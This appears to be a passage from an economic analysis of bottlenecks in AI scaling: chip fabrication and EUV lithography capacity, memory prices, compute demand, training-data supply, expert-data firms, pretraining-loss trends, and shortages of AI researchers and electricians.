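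Stratechery concludes that TSMC "didn't buy the hype". TSMC's later investment supports the view that it could have expanded sooner. The company raised investment by 37 percent in 2025, to $41 billion, and planned to raise it by about another 50 percent in 2026. The earlier years of flat investment are therefore little evidence of how fast TSMC can build.

But many of TSMC's customers made the same mistake. Patel says Google raised its orders for its own AI chips several times within six weeks in 2025. When Google asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Nvidia had ordered much earlier, and SemiAnalysis expects it to take over 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2027. Patel says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong. If it is broadly right, TSMC could have avoided the shortage only by building for demand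 that some of its largest customers had not yet recognised.

Tying investment to revenue would have the same effect. TechSoda reports that TSMC kept investment at around 30 percent of revenue for three years. Under such a rule, a jump in demand raises investment only after it raises revenue, and the new fabs come two or three years after that.

TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 from $52 billion to $56 billion in January to $60 billion to $64 billion by July. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC kept the July range on its October earnings call and expected revenue to grow about 44 percent in 2026. That implies revenue of roughly $176 billion, so investment would be about 35 percent of revenue. Analysts expected around $75 billion of investment in 2027, and some expected as much as $90 billion.

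TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction in October. Four of them will make 3-nanometer chips, although the company normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target. These four plants, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, are due to start production between the first half of 2027 and 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its capacity for the newer 2-nanometer process in 2027. Until the new plants open, TSMC is converting machines from older processes and getting more wafers out of existing plants.

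TSMC's latest results show little sign of weak demand. Third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion, up 41 percent on a year earlier, and net profit rose 69 percent to a record. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a small fall in gross margin, to 66.4 percent, to the start of large-scale 2-nanometer production. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei thought the gap between demand and supply was still large. He couldn't say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC was expanding.

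#### Why TSMC is still cautious

Nearly all of a chip manufacturer's costs are for plants and machines, and they continue if orders stop. Wei said in January that the size of the investment made him "very nervous" and that a careless decision would be "a big disaster".

TSMC also doubts the total of its customers' forecasts. On the July call, Wei said that every customer tells the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if three AI companies each expect to win half of a market, their chip orders will total 1.5 times what the market needs. TSMC therefore sends its own staff to check that data centers are being built and have power, so that its chips don't end up in storage.

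TSMC's third reason was weak demand outside AI. In October it was planning cautiously for 2027 because more expensive components and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer electronics sales. Memory is one of those components, so AI's demand for memory is reducing other customers' demand for TSMC's chips.

Stratechery argues that this caution is rational for TSMC but expensive for everyone else, since the hyperscalers lose the revenue that the missing chips would have earned. TSMC's margins are so high that the newsvendor rule would favour building extra capacity, but a company with few competitors loses little business by building less. Stratechery proposes that chip buyers turn Samsung or Intel into real alternatives. That could improve supply in the 2030s, but Wei estimates that adopting a new manufacturer and bringing its production up to volume takes about five years.

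TSMC's prices also reflect only part of the shortage. Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. The shortage mainly limits how many wafers those customers can buy.

### Memory after the glut

Memory prices have risen much further. Patel estimates that DRAM used to cost $3 to $4 a gigabyte and had reached about $12 by early 2026. Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin. These are the usual signs of a severe shortage, which in this case followed a glut.

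Memory makers lost money in 2023, when they had more capacity than buyers wanted. Prices stayed low, and the companies built no new fabs for three or four years. Demand from AI then grew because models were starting to work through longer documents and chains of reasoning, and an accelerator has to keep that text in memory while it produces an answer. Patel says SemiAnalysis was predicting a surge in demand from 2024, though a firm that sells forecasts is more likely to recall the ones that came true.

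This demand took about a year to show up in prices, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. The new fabs need about two years, so Patel expects no meaningful relief before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, the companies have raised output at existing sites, and Micron bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips.

HBM makes the shortage worse for other memory buyers because a wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Each gigabyte that goes to an accelerator therefore takes three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM from phone and PC makers. Patel estimates that memory makes up about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' investment in 2026. At that share, a further doubling of the price would raise their costs by almost a third, so AI companies can no longer ignore the price of memory.

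The same events could produce another glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of future overcapacity. Because all the memory makers reacted to the same price rise, much of their new capacity will arrive at about the same time. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to grow by more than 75 percent in 2026.

HBM could also deepen a glut. If a quarter of all DRAM wafers went into HBM and AI companies stopped buying it, memory makers could switch those wafers back to ordinary DRAM and raise its supply by a third without any new fabs. Long supply contracts reduce the risk to memory makers, and Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals in early 2026. But after the 2023 glut, they still have good reason to build less capacity than their customers ask for.

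### How many gigawatts the lithography machines allow

Patel's argument for a harder limit starts from one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, which entered production in 2026. Making them takes about 55,000 wafers on the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3-nanometer wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million for all 55,000. Patel estimates that all the wafers together need about 2 million exposures, which leaves roughly five for each of the other wafers.

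An EUV machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so in a year it manages

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 exposures

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. These machines keep working, so the same machines can supply a new gigawatt of chips every year.

Patel estimated that chipmakers already owned 250 to 300 EUV machines and that ASML would ship about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even with an aggressive expansion. That comes to about 700 machines, enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them were used for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of that output. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year, and Patel expects Anthropic and Google to want about as much as OpenAI. Together, the four companies would need more than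 200 gigawatts a year.

ASML has since announced a faster expansion. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 in 2026, planned to add 30 percent in 2027, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. That would be about 110 machines in 2028, roughly the number Patel expected for 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML no longer expected to meet all demand in 2027 and 2028, was looking for ways to add more capacity, and had begun building a second campus.

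The table shows how much this matters. It starts from 275 machines and leaves out those ASML ships during 2030, because they won't work for the full year. For Patel's case, it assumes a steady rise from 80 machines in 2027 to 100 in 2030.

| | Patel's forecast | ASML's plan, level after 2028 | ASML's plan, growing 30% in 2029 too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines shipped, 2026 to 2029 | 330 | 369 | 402 |
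| Machines working throughout 2030 | 605 | 644 | 677 |
| Gigawatts of chips in 2030 if AI gets them all | 178 | 189 | 199 |

The faster expansion raises the total for 2030 by only about a tenth, because most of the machines that will be working then already exist or are due within two years. This is the strongest part of Patel's case, since it holds even if ASML can grow, as long as the growth comes too late to change the 2030 total much.

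Patel's claim that ASML can't grow quickly is weaker. He bases it on the complexity of ASML's machine. The light source hits each falling droplet of tin with a laser three times, the mirrors come from a small group of specialists at Zeiss, and more than 10,000 suppliers contribute parts. But Patel also says that ASML and Zeiss had not tried to expand massively because they did not believe the forecasts of AI demand. Their past output is therefore poor evidence of what they could do. In *ASML Holding NV*, a transcript of an ASML earnings call, the company's chief executive expected shipments in 2026 to be more than 50 percent higher than in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect capacity that was idle in 2025.

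Buyers could afford a larger expansion. The ASML machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion. Doubling ASML's prices would add at most 2.4 percent to the cost of the data center, and probably much less, since each machine lasts for many years. ASML has not raised its prices by more than its machines have improved, so neither it nor its suppliers have received the price signal that usually accompanies a shortage.

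Several other assumptions could also change the result. Patel deliberately left out improvements to the machines. If the average machine exposed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the limit would rise by a third. New types of DRAM that stack memory cells vertically would need fewer exposures per gigabyte, but Patel doesn't expect them before the end of the decade. Some of the machines will also still make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. If half are used for AI, the limit for 2030 falls to between 90 and 100 gigawatts.

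Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older processes that don't need EUV, as China does. Patel doubts this would help much, because an AI model runs on many chips at once and loses speed whenever data passes between them. In one comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell chips served models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, far more than the difference in their calculating speeds would suggest. But Patel says Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so most of the gain must have come from better design and networking. Engineers could bring some, but not all, of those improvements to older processes. Older fabs are a poor substitute at today's prices but might become a reasonable one in a severe shortage.

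TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans, because it arranges its equipment well in advance. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply. Both statements are consistent with ASML's, since the largest customer can be well supplied while smaller ones wait.

### The compute crunch

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the shortage from the demand side, with demand for tokens growing roughly tenfold a year and capacity growing 3.4-fold.

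To estimate capacity, Epoch AI modelled how a rack of 72 Blackwell chips would serve Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The rack first reads each user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answers one token at a time, and for every token it has to fetch the whole model from memory again. Calculation and fetching can overlap, so the slower of the two determines the speed. For a group of B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the times in milliseconds are

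Calculation: 1.5·B

Fetching from memory: 869 + 0.5·B

With few users, the rack spends most of its time fetching the model, so another user adds little time. At about 869 users, fetching takes as long as computing, and adding more users no longer increases the rack's output. A more detailed version of this calculation gave about 640,000 tokens a second for each rack. Speeds in real tests were lower, mainly because memory ran at about 30 percent of its rated speed, which reduced the figure to 400,000. Multiplying that by the roughly 48,000 racks in the world gives the upper estimate of 20 billion tokens a second.

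The lower estimate, 500 million, is for prompts of 128,000 tokens. AI agents that write software often send prompts this long, so one of the fastest-growing uses of AI is also among the most expensive to serve. There was no general shortage for short requests. Epoch AI calculated that the chips could have handled all the world's token use with a model of this size, even though the estimate covers only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

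The 3.4 figure for capacity measures growth in the chips' total calculating speed. Their memory speed has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but in the long run whichever grows more slowly sets the limit.

The tenfold figure for demand comes largely from counts of tokens that companies served, so the capacity to produce those tokens already existed. If use grew tenfold while hardware grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of about three probably came from smaller models, more efficient software and chips that had been idle. The tenfold figure therefore partly reflects how much these had already substituted for new hardware. Prices per token also fell over the period, so some of the growth came from lower prices rather than from a rise in what buyers would purchase at a fixed price.

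A chip shortage would first lead to higher prices and more use of smaller models. If demand for the largest models outgrows the supply of chips, their price rises, and the buyers who gain least from them switch to smaller ones. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go to uses such as programming, where better answers justify the cost. Everyone else would use smaller models, which have been quickly catching up with the best older ones. AI companies would also have more reason to make their models cheaper to run. Developers could still train better models, but they would give up more revenue for every chip they used for research.

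Rental prices already show that buyers can't get enough new AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from the Hopper generation, cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and Patel says it rented for around $2 an hour in 2024. If buyers could get as many newer chips as they wanted, the H100's rental price should have fallen to about $1 by 2026. Instead, some AI companies signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40.

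Data from late 2026 show new AI capacity doubling about every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold a year covers all installed capacity, while the newer figure covers only additions, but if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will soon grow at nearly the same rate. After two years at 2.5-fold, developers would have a little over half the capacity that 3.4-fold growth would have given them, and they would reach that higher level about eight months late.

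The lithography limit could force even this pace of growth to slow around 2029. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's 2024 report assumed that chips would improve by about 40 percent a year, so if the nine-month figure measures computing speed, the gigawatts need to grow only about 1.8-fold a year. Under ASML's current plans, the American additions alone would then need about a quarter of the world's EUV capacity in 2026, half in 2028, nearly three-quarters in 2029 and all of it in 2030. By 2029, the rate of new construction would be several times higher than in 2026. Better machines would push these dates back, and demand from other countries would bring them forward.

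## Training data

Developers train a model in two main stages, which use different kinds of data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the public web. Developers then train it on answers written by experts and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to a good result.

The supply of public text hardly responds to AI companies' demand. People wrote the web for each other, and a bigger budget at OpenAI won't lead them to write more forum posts. Demand does increase the supply of expert answers, graded tasks and practice environments (software in which a model can attempt tasks and get a score). These were scarce ten years ago partly because nobody was buying them, so the low output then didn't show how fast production could grow. The well-known forecasts that AI would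 run out of data were about public text.

### When text was supposed to run out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, probably before 2026. Their 2024 revision moved the most likely year to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Like Crookes with Chilean nitrate, they compared a limited stock with growing use. In the 2024 version, they estimated that Google's index covered about 250 billion web pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token takes up about 4 bytes:

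250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The researchers thought developers could train on only 10 to 40 percent of this text without making their models worse. But a model can also learn from the same text several times, which they treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much. At 20 percent and a factor of four, the usable stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

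The largest training sets of the time had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would use up the stock of usable text in a little over four years. Because use was growing so fast, doubling the stock would have added only nine or ten months.

The date moved between the two versions because researchers learned more about existing text. The 2022 version counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In 2023 one team found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Another team found that repeating text did little harm, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Together, these revisions made the estimated stock 10 to 25 times as large, enough to last two and a half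 to four years longer if use grows 2.4-fold a year. The original forecast had underestimated supply, even though the amount of text on the web had hardly changed.

December 2026 falls within the revised range, and developers are still finding enough data to improve pretraining. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models lists a training set of about 36 trillion tokens, more than the 24 trillion that the trend implied for that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close the leading developers are to the limit. Data had the widest range of estimates among the four constraints in Epoch AI's 2024 scaling report.

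### Getting more out of the same text

Repeating text is the easiest way to stretch the stock. According to research that Villalobos and colleagues cite, repeating text and adding more computer code can make up for the loss of up to three-quarters of a text collection. But the model learns less from each further pass. Even a fivefold gain covers less than two years of growth at 2.4-fold a year, and developers can make most of that gain only once.

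Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion, together about three times the text on the indexed web. It is much less clear how much a model learns about law or chemistry from a token of video.

Developers also use models to write training data. For Qwen3, Alibaba had earlier models produce trillions of tokens of textbooks, exercises and code. Such synthetic data can explain familiar material more clearly or in more ways, but it can't add facts that the model never learned, and it may repeat the model's mistakes. An independent check makes the data more useful. If a model writes a hundred programs to solve a problem and a test shows that three of them work, developers can train the next model on correct solutions to a problem that the first one usually got wrong.

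Developers can generate more training data by spending more on compute. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Each attempt is new data. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), says that a shortage of high-quality data "may be overcome relatively smoothly" in this way. If that is right, a shortage of text mostly increases the demand for chips.

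### The market for expert work

People still have to write the tasks, build the environments and grade the answers that no program can check. This work used to be mostly labelling pictures for low pay. As models improved, AI companies began to hire doctors, lawyers and programmers, usually through specialised firms.

These firms grew quickly. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale AI had taken in $870 million. Investors valued a third firm, Mercor, at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October. By then Mercor said it was paying its experts more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. Mercor probably grew partly because some of Scale's customers left after Meta bought nearly half of Scale in June 2025.

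The training data market is small compared with AI companies' other costs. Surge and Scale's combined 2024 revenue equals about 4 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. By the Hicks–Marshall rule, a developer with expensive chips would keep buying expert work even at a much higher price.

Supply should also respond quickly, since a firm that hires contractors by the hour doesn't have to build a factory. It loses little if orders stop, so under the newsvendor rule it has good reason to prepare for high demand. The firm can also divert people from other work. Suppose AI companies buy 1 percent of all lawyers' working hours. With the numbers from the earlier diversion example, the elasticity of supply to AI companies would be about 60. The elasticity would be far lower in a field with only a few hundred qualified people. Good environments also need skilled engineers, whom AI companies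 want for other jobs.

Demand is probably the greater risk for the firms themselves. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies* reports, citing company documents, that Mercor depends on a few large customers. A single cancelled contract could therefore reduce revenue even with no shortage of experts.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of how well its pretraining had been going. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use this measure to agree on safety limits.

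Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. For each of the N tokens in the sample, let p be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

A lower loss means better predictions. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

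*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

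Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that before the acceleration, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss then fell steeply, although the public web was much the same. Anyone who had seen only the earlier years could easily have concluded that useful text was running out.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of compute in a few months. The figures fit this fairly well. Spread over the whole period since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 amounts to only 0.04 or 0.05 a year. The ratio of seven is so high partly because OpenAI had made so little progress before.

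Anthropic's record also points to catching up. In December its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. The companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. But both could train on the same public web, so a shortage of public text can't easily explain why only OpenAI's loss stalled.

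#### Why falling loss doesn't prove that data is plentiful

A developer can lower loss for years on a fixed stock of text by training larger models or improving its methods. OpenAI's chart shows loss by date but not the data or compute used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart as evidence of continued progress but wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would still not show how much data each model used.

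Researchers disagree about how far better methods can replace data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites three papers that identify a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, and one that argues that most improvements in training methods have the same effect as adding data. On that view, the effective stock of data keeps growing even if people write nothing new. The size of the overall improvement in methods is also uncertain, and the paper lists its pace inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns. It estimates that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, but GPT-2 is a fairly weak model, and the reduction in data needed could be much smaller.

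The test is also narrow, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Later models also split text into tokens differently, often into longer ones. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change would tend to raise the loss per token, which could hide progress around GPT-4o but wouldn't easily explain the drop in 2026.

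Ord also objected that the sample consists of code, which recent models have trained on more heavily. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that their losses on code and on web text were strongly correlated. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models may differ.

Finally, loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so OpenAI's record is no evidence about the supply of expert data or practice tasks. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss. Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent (range 35 to 75 percent)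 of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies, a halt in pretraining progress would roughly halve the speed of AI progress. The estimate also includes gains from better methods and longer reasoning, so it doesn't show how much new data alone contributed.

### Tasks that give slow or doubtful results

The best remaining case for a data limit concerns tasks that a computer can't check quickly. A program can test a piece of code in a minute, so a model learning to program can try something, see the result and try again hundreds of times a day. But suppose a company wants to train a model to advise beekeepers on getting their hives through the winter. Beekeepers find out in spring which hives survived. The company could pay 10,000 of them to follow the model's advice, but the results would all arrive at about the same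 time, and the company would have to wait another year to test what the model had learned. Doubling the budget would increase the number of results each spring but wouldn't shorten that wait.

Drug trials, crop breeding and many engineering projects have the same problem. Developers can train on old records, build simulations or reward an early sign of success, such as the weight of a hive in December. These substitutes are useful as long as they predict the real outcome. Training can make them less predictive, because a model may learn to produce hives that are heavy in December but still die in February.

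Tasks that are expensive to check are less of an obstacle than tasks where experts can't agree on the right answer. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs five hours to grade one attempt, a million graded attempts cost $500 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. Paying for a second opinion helps less with a business strategy or a judgment about which research question matters, because it may just add another disagreement. Once a model surpasses its graders in knowledge, they may also reward answers for being persuasive rather than correct.

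How much this slows AI progress depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning and reasoning. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on it continued at the old pace, possibly because developers hadn't trained for such conditions. The skills may therefore carry over only partly, but this is a single test that involves writing code, so it is weak evidence about fields such as medicine or management.

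AI research involves both kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that models get much better at some kinds of optimisation without getting better at every kind of research AI progress needs. A model can find out within minutes whether a change makes a program run faster. Testing whether a new training method still helps at the largest scale may require a training run of that size, which takes months and a large share of a company's chips.

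## Researchers and skilled workers

AI companies also need people who can judge which experiments are worth the time and computing power they take. Employers have complained of a shortage of scientists and engineers since the 1950s. Economists who studied these complaints found that jobs can stay unfilled for years even when plenty of people could learn to do them.

### Dynamic shortages

In the 1950s, American companies struggled to hire engineers even though pay was rising. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959). Demand kept growing, so by the time employers had raised pay enough to fill last year's jobs, they had new ones to fill.

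Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics. A version for one occupation can reuse the earlier symbols, with e for the elasticity of supply and d for the elasticity of demand. Let g be the yearly growth in the number of people employers want at a given salary, and X the percentage by which that number exceeds the people available. Employers raise pay by k·X percent a year, so k measures how quickly they react. The gap then approaches

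X = g/(k·(e + d))

and pay ends up rising by g/(e + d) a year. Suppose g is 10 percent and e, d and k are all 0.5. The gap settles at 20 percent, and pay rises 10 percent a year for as long as demand keeps growing. If demand stops growing, half the gap closes in about seventeen months.

If the number of able people is fixed, e is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap settles at 40 percent and pay rises 20 percent a year, but employment doesn't grow. Unfilled jobs and rising pay occur in both cases, so a forecaster also needs to check whether the number of people doing the work is increasing.

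In *How to Define Labour Shortage*, Köllő, Nagy and Tóth explain that k depends partly on institutions and on how many workers have long-term contracts. They also warn that complaints of shortage often come from firms that pay less than the market rate.

In Arrow's model, supply responds to pay immediately, but an engineering degree takes about four years. Students who enrol when pay is high all graduate at about the same time, which can turn a shortage into a surplus. The labour economist Richard Freeman described this as a cobweb cycle in 1971. It later happened in petroleum engineering, where oil companies had hired few new engineers for decades, then raised starting pay early this century. *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018) reports that five times as many people graduated in the subject in 2015 as in 2005–2006. Two leading departments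 had tried to limit their intake to avoid a glut, but other universities took the students. The class of 2015 was larger than the industry wanted, and oil prices had just fallen.

### The scientist shortage that didn't arrive

In the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation warned that the United States would fall 675,000 science and engineering degrees short by 2006. Its analysts expected the number of young people to fall and assumed that the same share of them would study these subjects. They compared the result with the number of degrees awarded in the mid-1980s, without forecasting how many graduates employers would want. Richard Atkinson, a former head of the agency, wrote in Science in 1990 of "a national crisis in the making".

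By the early 1990s, many new scientists couldn't find the jobs they had trained for. The end of the Cold War had cut military research, and a recession had cut other hiring. Supply also held up better than the NSF had assumed, because more women took science degrees and more scientists came from abroad. Freeman and Salzman note that the NSF's head eventually apologised for the agency's part in the alarm.

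The analysts could have checked pay, which would have risen quickly if employers were already short of scientists. But they couldn't have predicted the Soviet Union's collapse from pay in 1989. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum's history of such warnings, as summarised in a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, describes repeated cycles of alarm, boom and bust, each lasting ten to twenty years. Warnings of a shortage often led the government to spend more on research and admit more foreign workers. That spending raised both supply and demand, and the boom ended when the money ran out.

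### How much research more money buys

Most research spending goes on salaries. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that the supply of researchers responded little to pay, so a significant fraction of any increase in public funding went into higher wages. Conventional estimates of what this funding achieves may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high.

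Pay rose most in the specialties that the government was funding. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, Goolsbee found large effects on pay for aeronautical and electrical engineers, among others, but not for civil or mining engineers, who did little military work. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result. The higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no public money, so some of them presumably did less of it.

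Goolsbee's finding is consistent with the boom in petroleum engineers. A bigger budget can't immediately produce more researchers, but universities had about ten years to train new petroleum engineers. Even a large increase in graduates takes time to change a workforce. If each year's new graduates normally equal 3 percent of a profession and replace those who leave, five times as many graduates would make the profession grow by 12 percent a year.

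The same problem affects estimates of AI research based on spending. If a company doubles its research payroll while pay rises 60 percent, it has only 25 percent more researchers.

### AI researchers

Pay for AI researchers has risen enough to show that they are in short supply. In 2023 Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their pay, put a typical OpenAI engineer's package at about $900,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That summer, according to the New York Times, Meta hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. The stock figures partly reflect investors' hopes for AI, so they probably exaggerate the shortage.

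Such offers can still make sense for the employer. If a company spends $20 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes that computing 1 percent more productive is worth $200 million a year.

Companies can get more competent researchers fairly quickly by hiring from neighbouring fields. Arrow pointed out in 1958 that many engineers could do the work of mathematicians or physicists, which eases a shortage in any one specialty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was a theoretical physicist, and OpenAI has run a six-month residency for people from fields such as physics and mathematics. The United States has more than 1.5 million software developers, and the leading AI companies employ only a small fraction of them. The evidence therefore fits a dynamic shortage of competent researchers much better than an absolute lack of able people.

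It is much harder to increase the small number of people who have led the largest training runs. If every AI company doubled its pay offers tomorrow, those people would earn more and some would change employers, but there would be no more of them next month. Their number can grow over several years. If twice as many people enter the field and they are as able as their predecessors, about twice as many should eventually reach any given standard. But they have to practise on large training runs, which only companies with huge numbers of chips can offer, so a shortage of chips can also slow the training of researchers.

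Immigration adds skilled workers faster than training does. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), employers have been able to add engineers within about a year since Congress expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. Congress caps the main type, the H-1B, at 85,000 new visas a year for companies, so higher pay can't increase the total. In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications, initially for one year. The fee is a small cost for a company hiring a star researcher but a large one for a start-up hiring a junior engineer. Visa rules mainly determine where researchers work, since a physicist whom the United States turns away may do the same research in London or Beijing.

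### Electricians and construction workers

The tests give a different result for the people who build data centers. Official figures show that electricians' median pay rose 3.5 percent, from $60,240 in 2022 to $62,350 in 2024, while consumer prices rose about 7 percent, so there was little sign of a national shortage before the largest projects began. But a median can hide high overtime pay at particular sites, and union contracts often fix rates for several years. A shortage of electricians may therefore delay projects before it raises median pay.

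American construction employment fell from 7.7 million in 2006 to about 5.4 million in early 2011, largely because the housing crash reduced demand, then recovered to more than 8 million by 2024. That growth of about 3 percent a year is a poor guide to how fast the workforce can expand, because demand for new buildings was weak for much of the period.

Data centers can easily hire electricians away from other projects while they need only a small share of them, but a rough calculation suggests that this share could grow quickly. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 1.2 gigawatts, had more than 6,000 workers at one point. At 5,000 workers per gigawatt, building 20 gigawatts at once takes 100,000 people. If half are electricians, that is about 6 percent of the 820,000 electricians in the US. With the elasticities from the earlier diversion example, the supply of electricians to data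 centers then has an elasticity of about 9, meaning that a 1 percent pay rise attracts about 9 percent more of them. But if construction grows 1.8-fold a year, data centers will need more than a third of all electricians after three years, and the elasticity will be close to 1. New power stations and transmission lines need electricians as well.

An apprenticeship takes four or five years, though apprentices do useful work long before they finish. Companies can also assemble electrical equipment in factories, where less experienced workers can do more of the job. *There Is No Labor Shortage*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes fiber-optic installers attracting recruits from other industries, including office workers. It objects to calling high wages a shortage, because a real shortage persists after prices have had time to adjust. Arrow's model shows why this distinction is hard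 to apply during a boom, when demand rises again before pay has caught up.

The hardest limits are probably local. Abilene has only about 130,000 people, so a company building a large site there has to bring in workers and house them. A company that wants to build faster in one small town may soon run out of housing for workers, even if there are plenty of electricians elsewhere in Texas.

### Falling computer science enrollment

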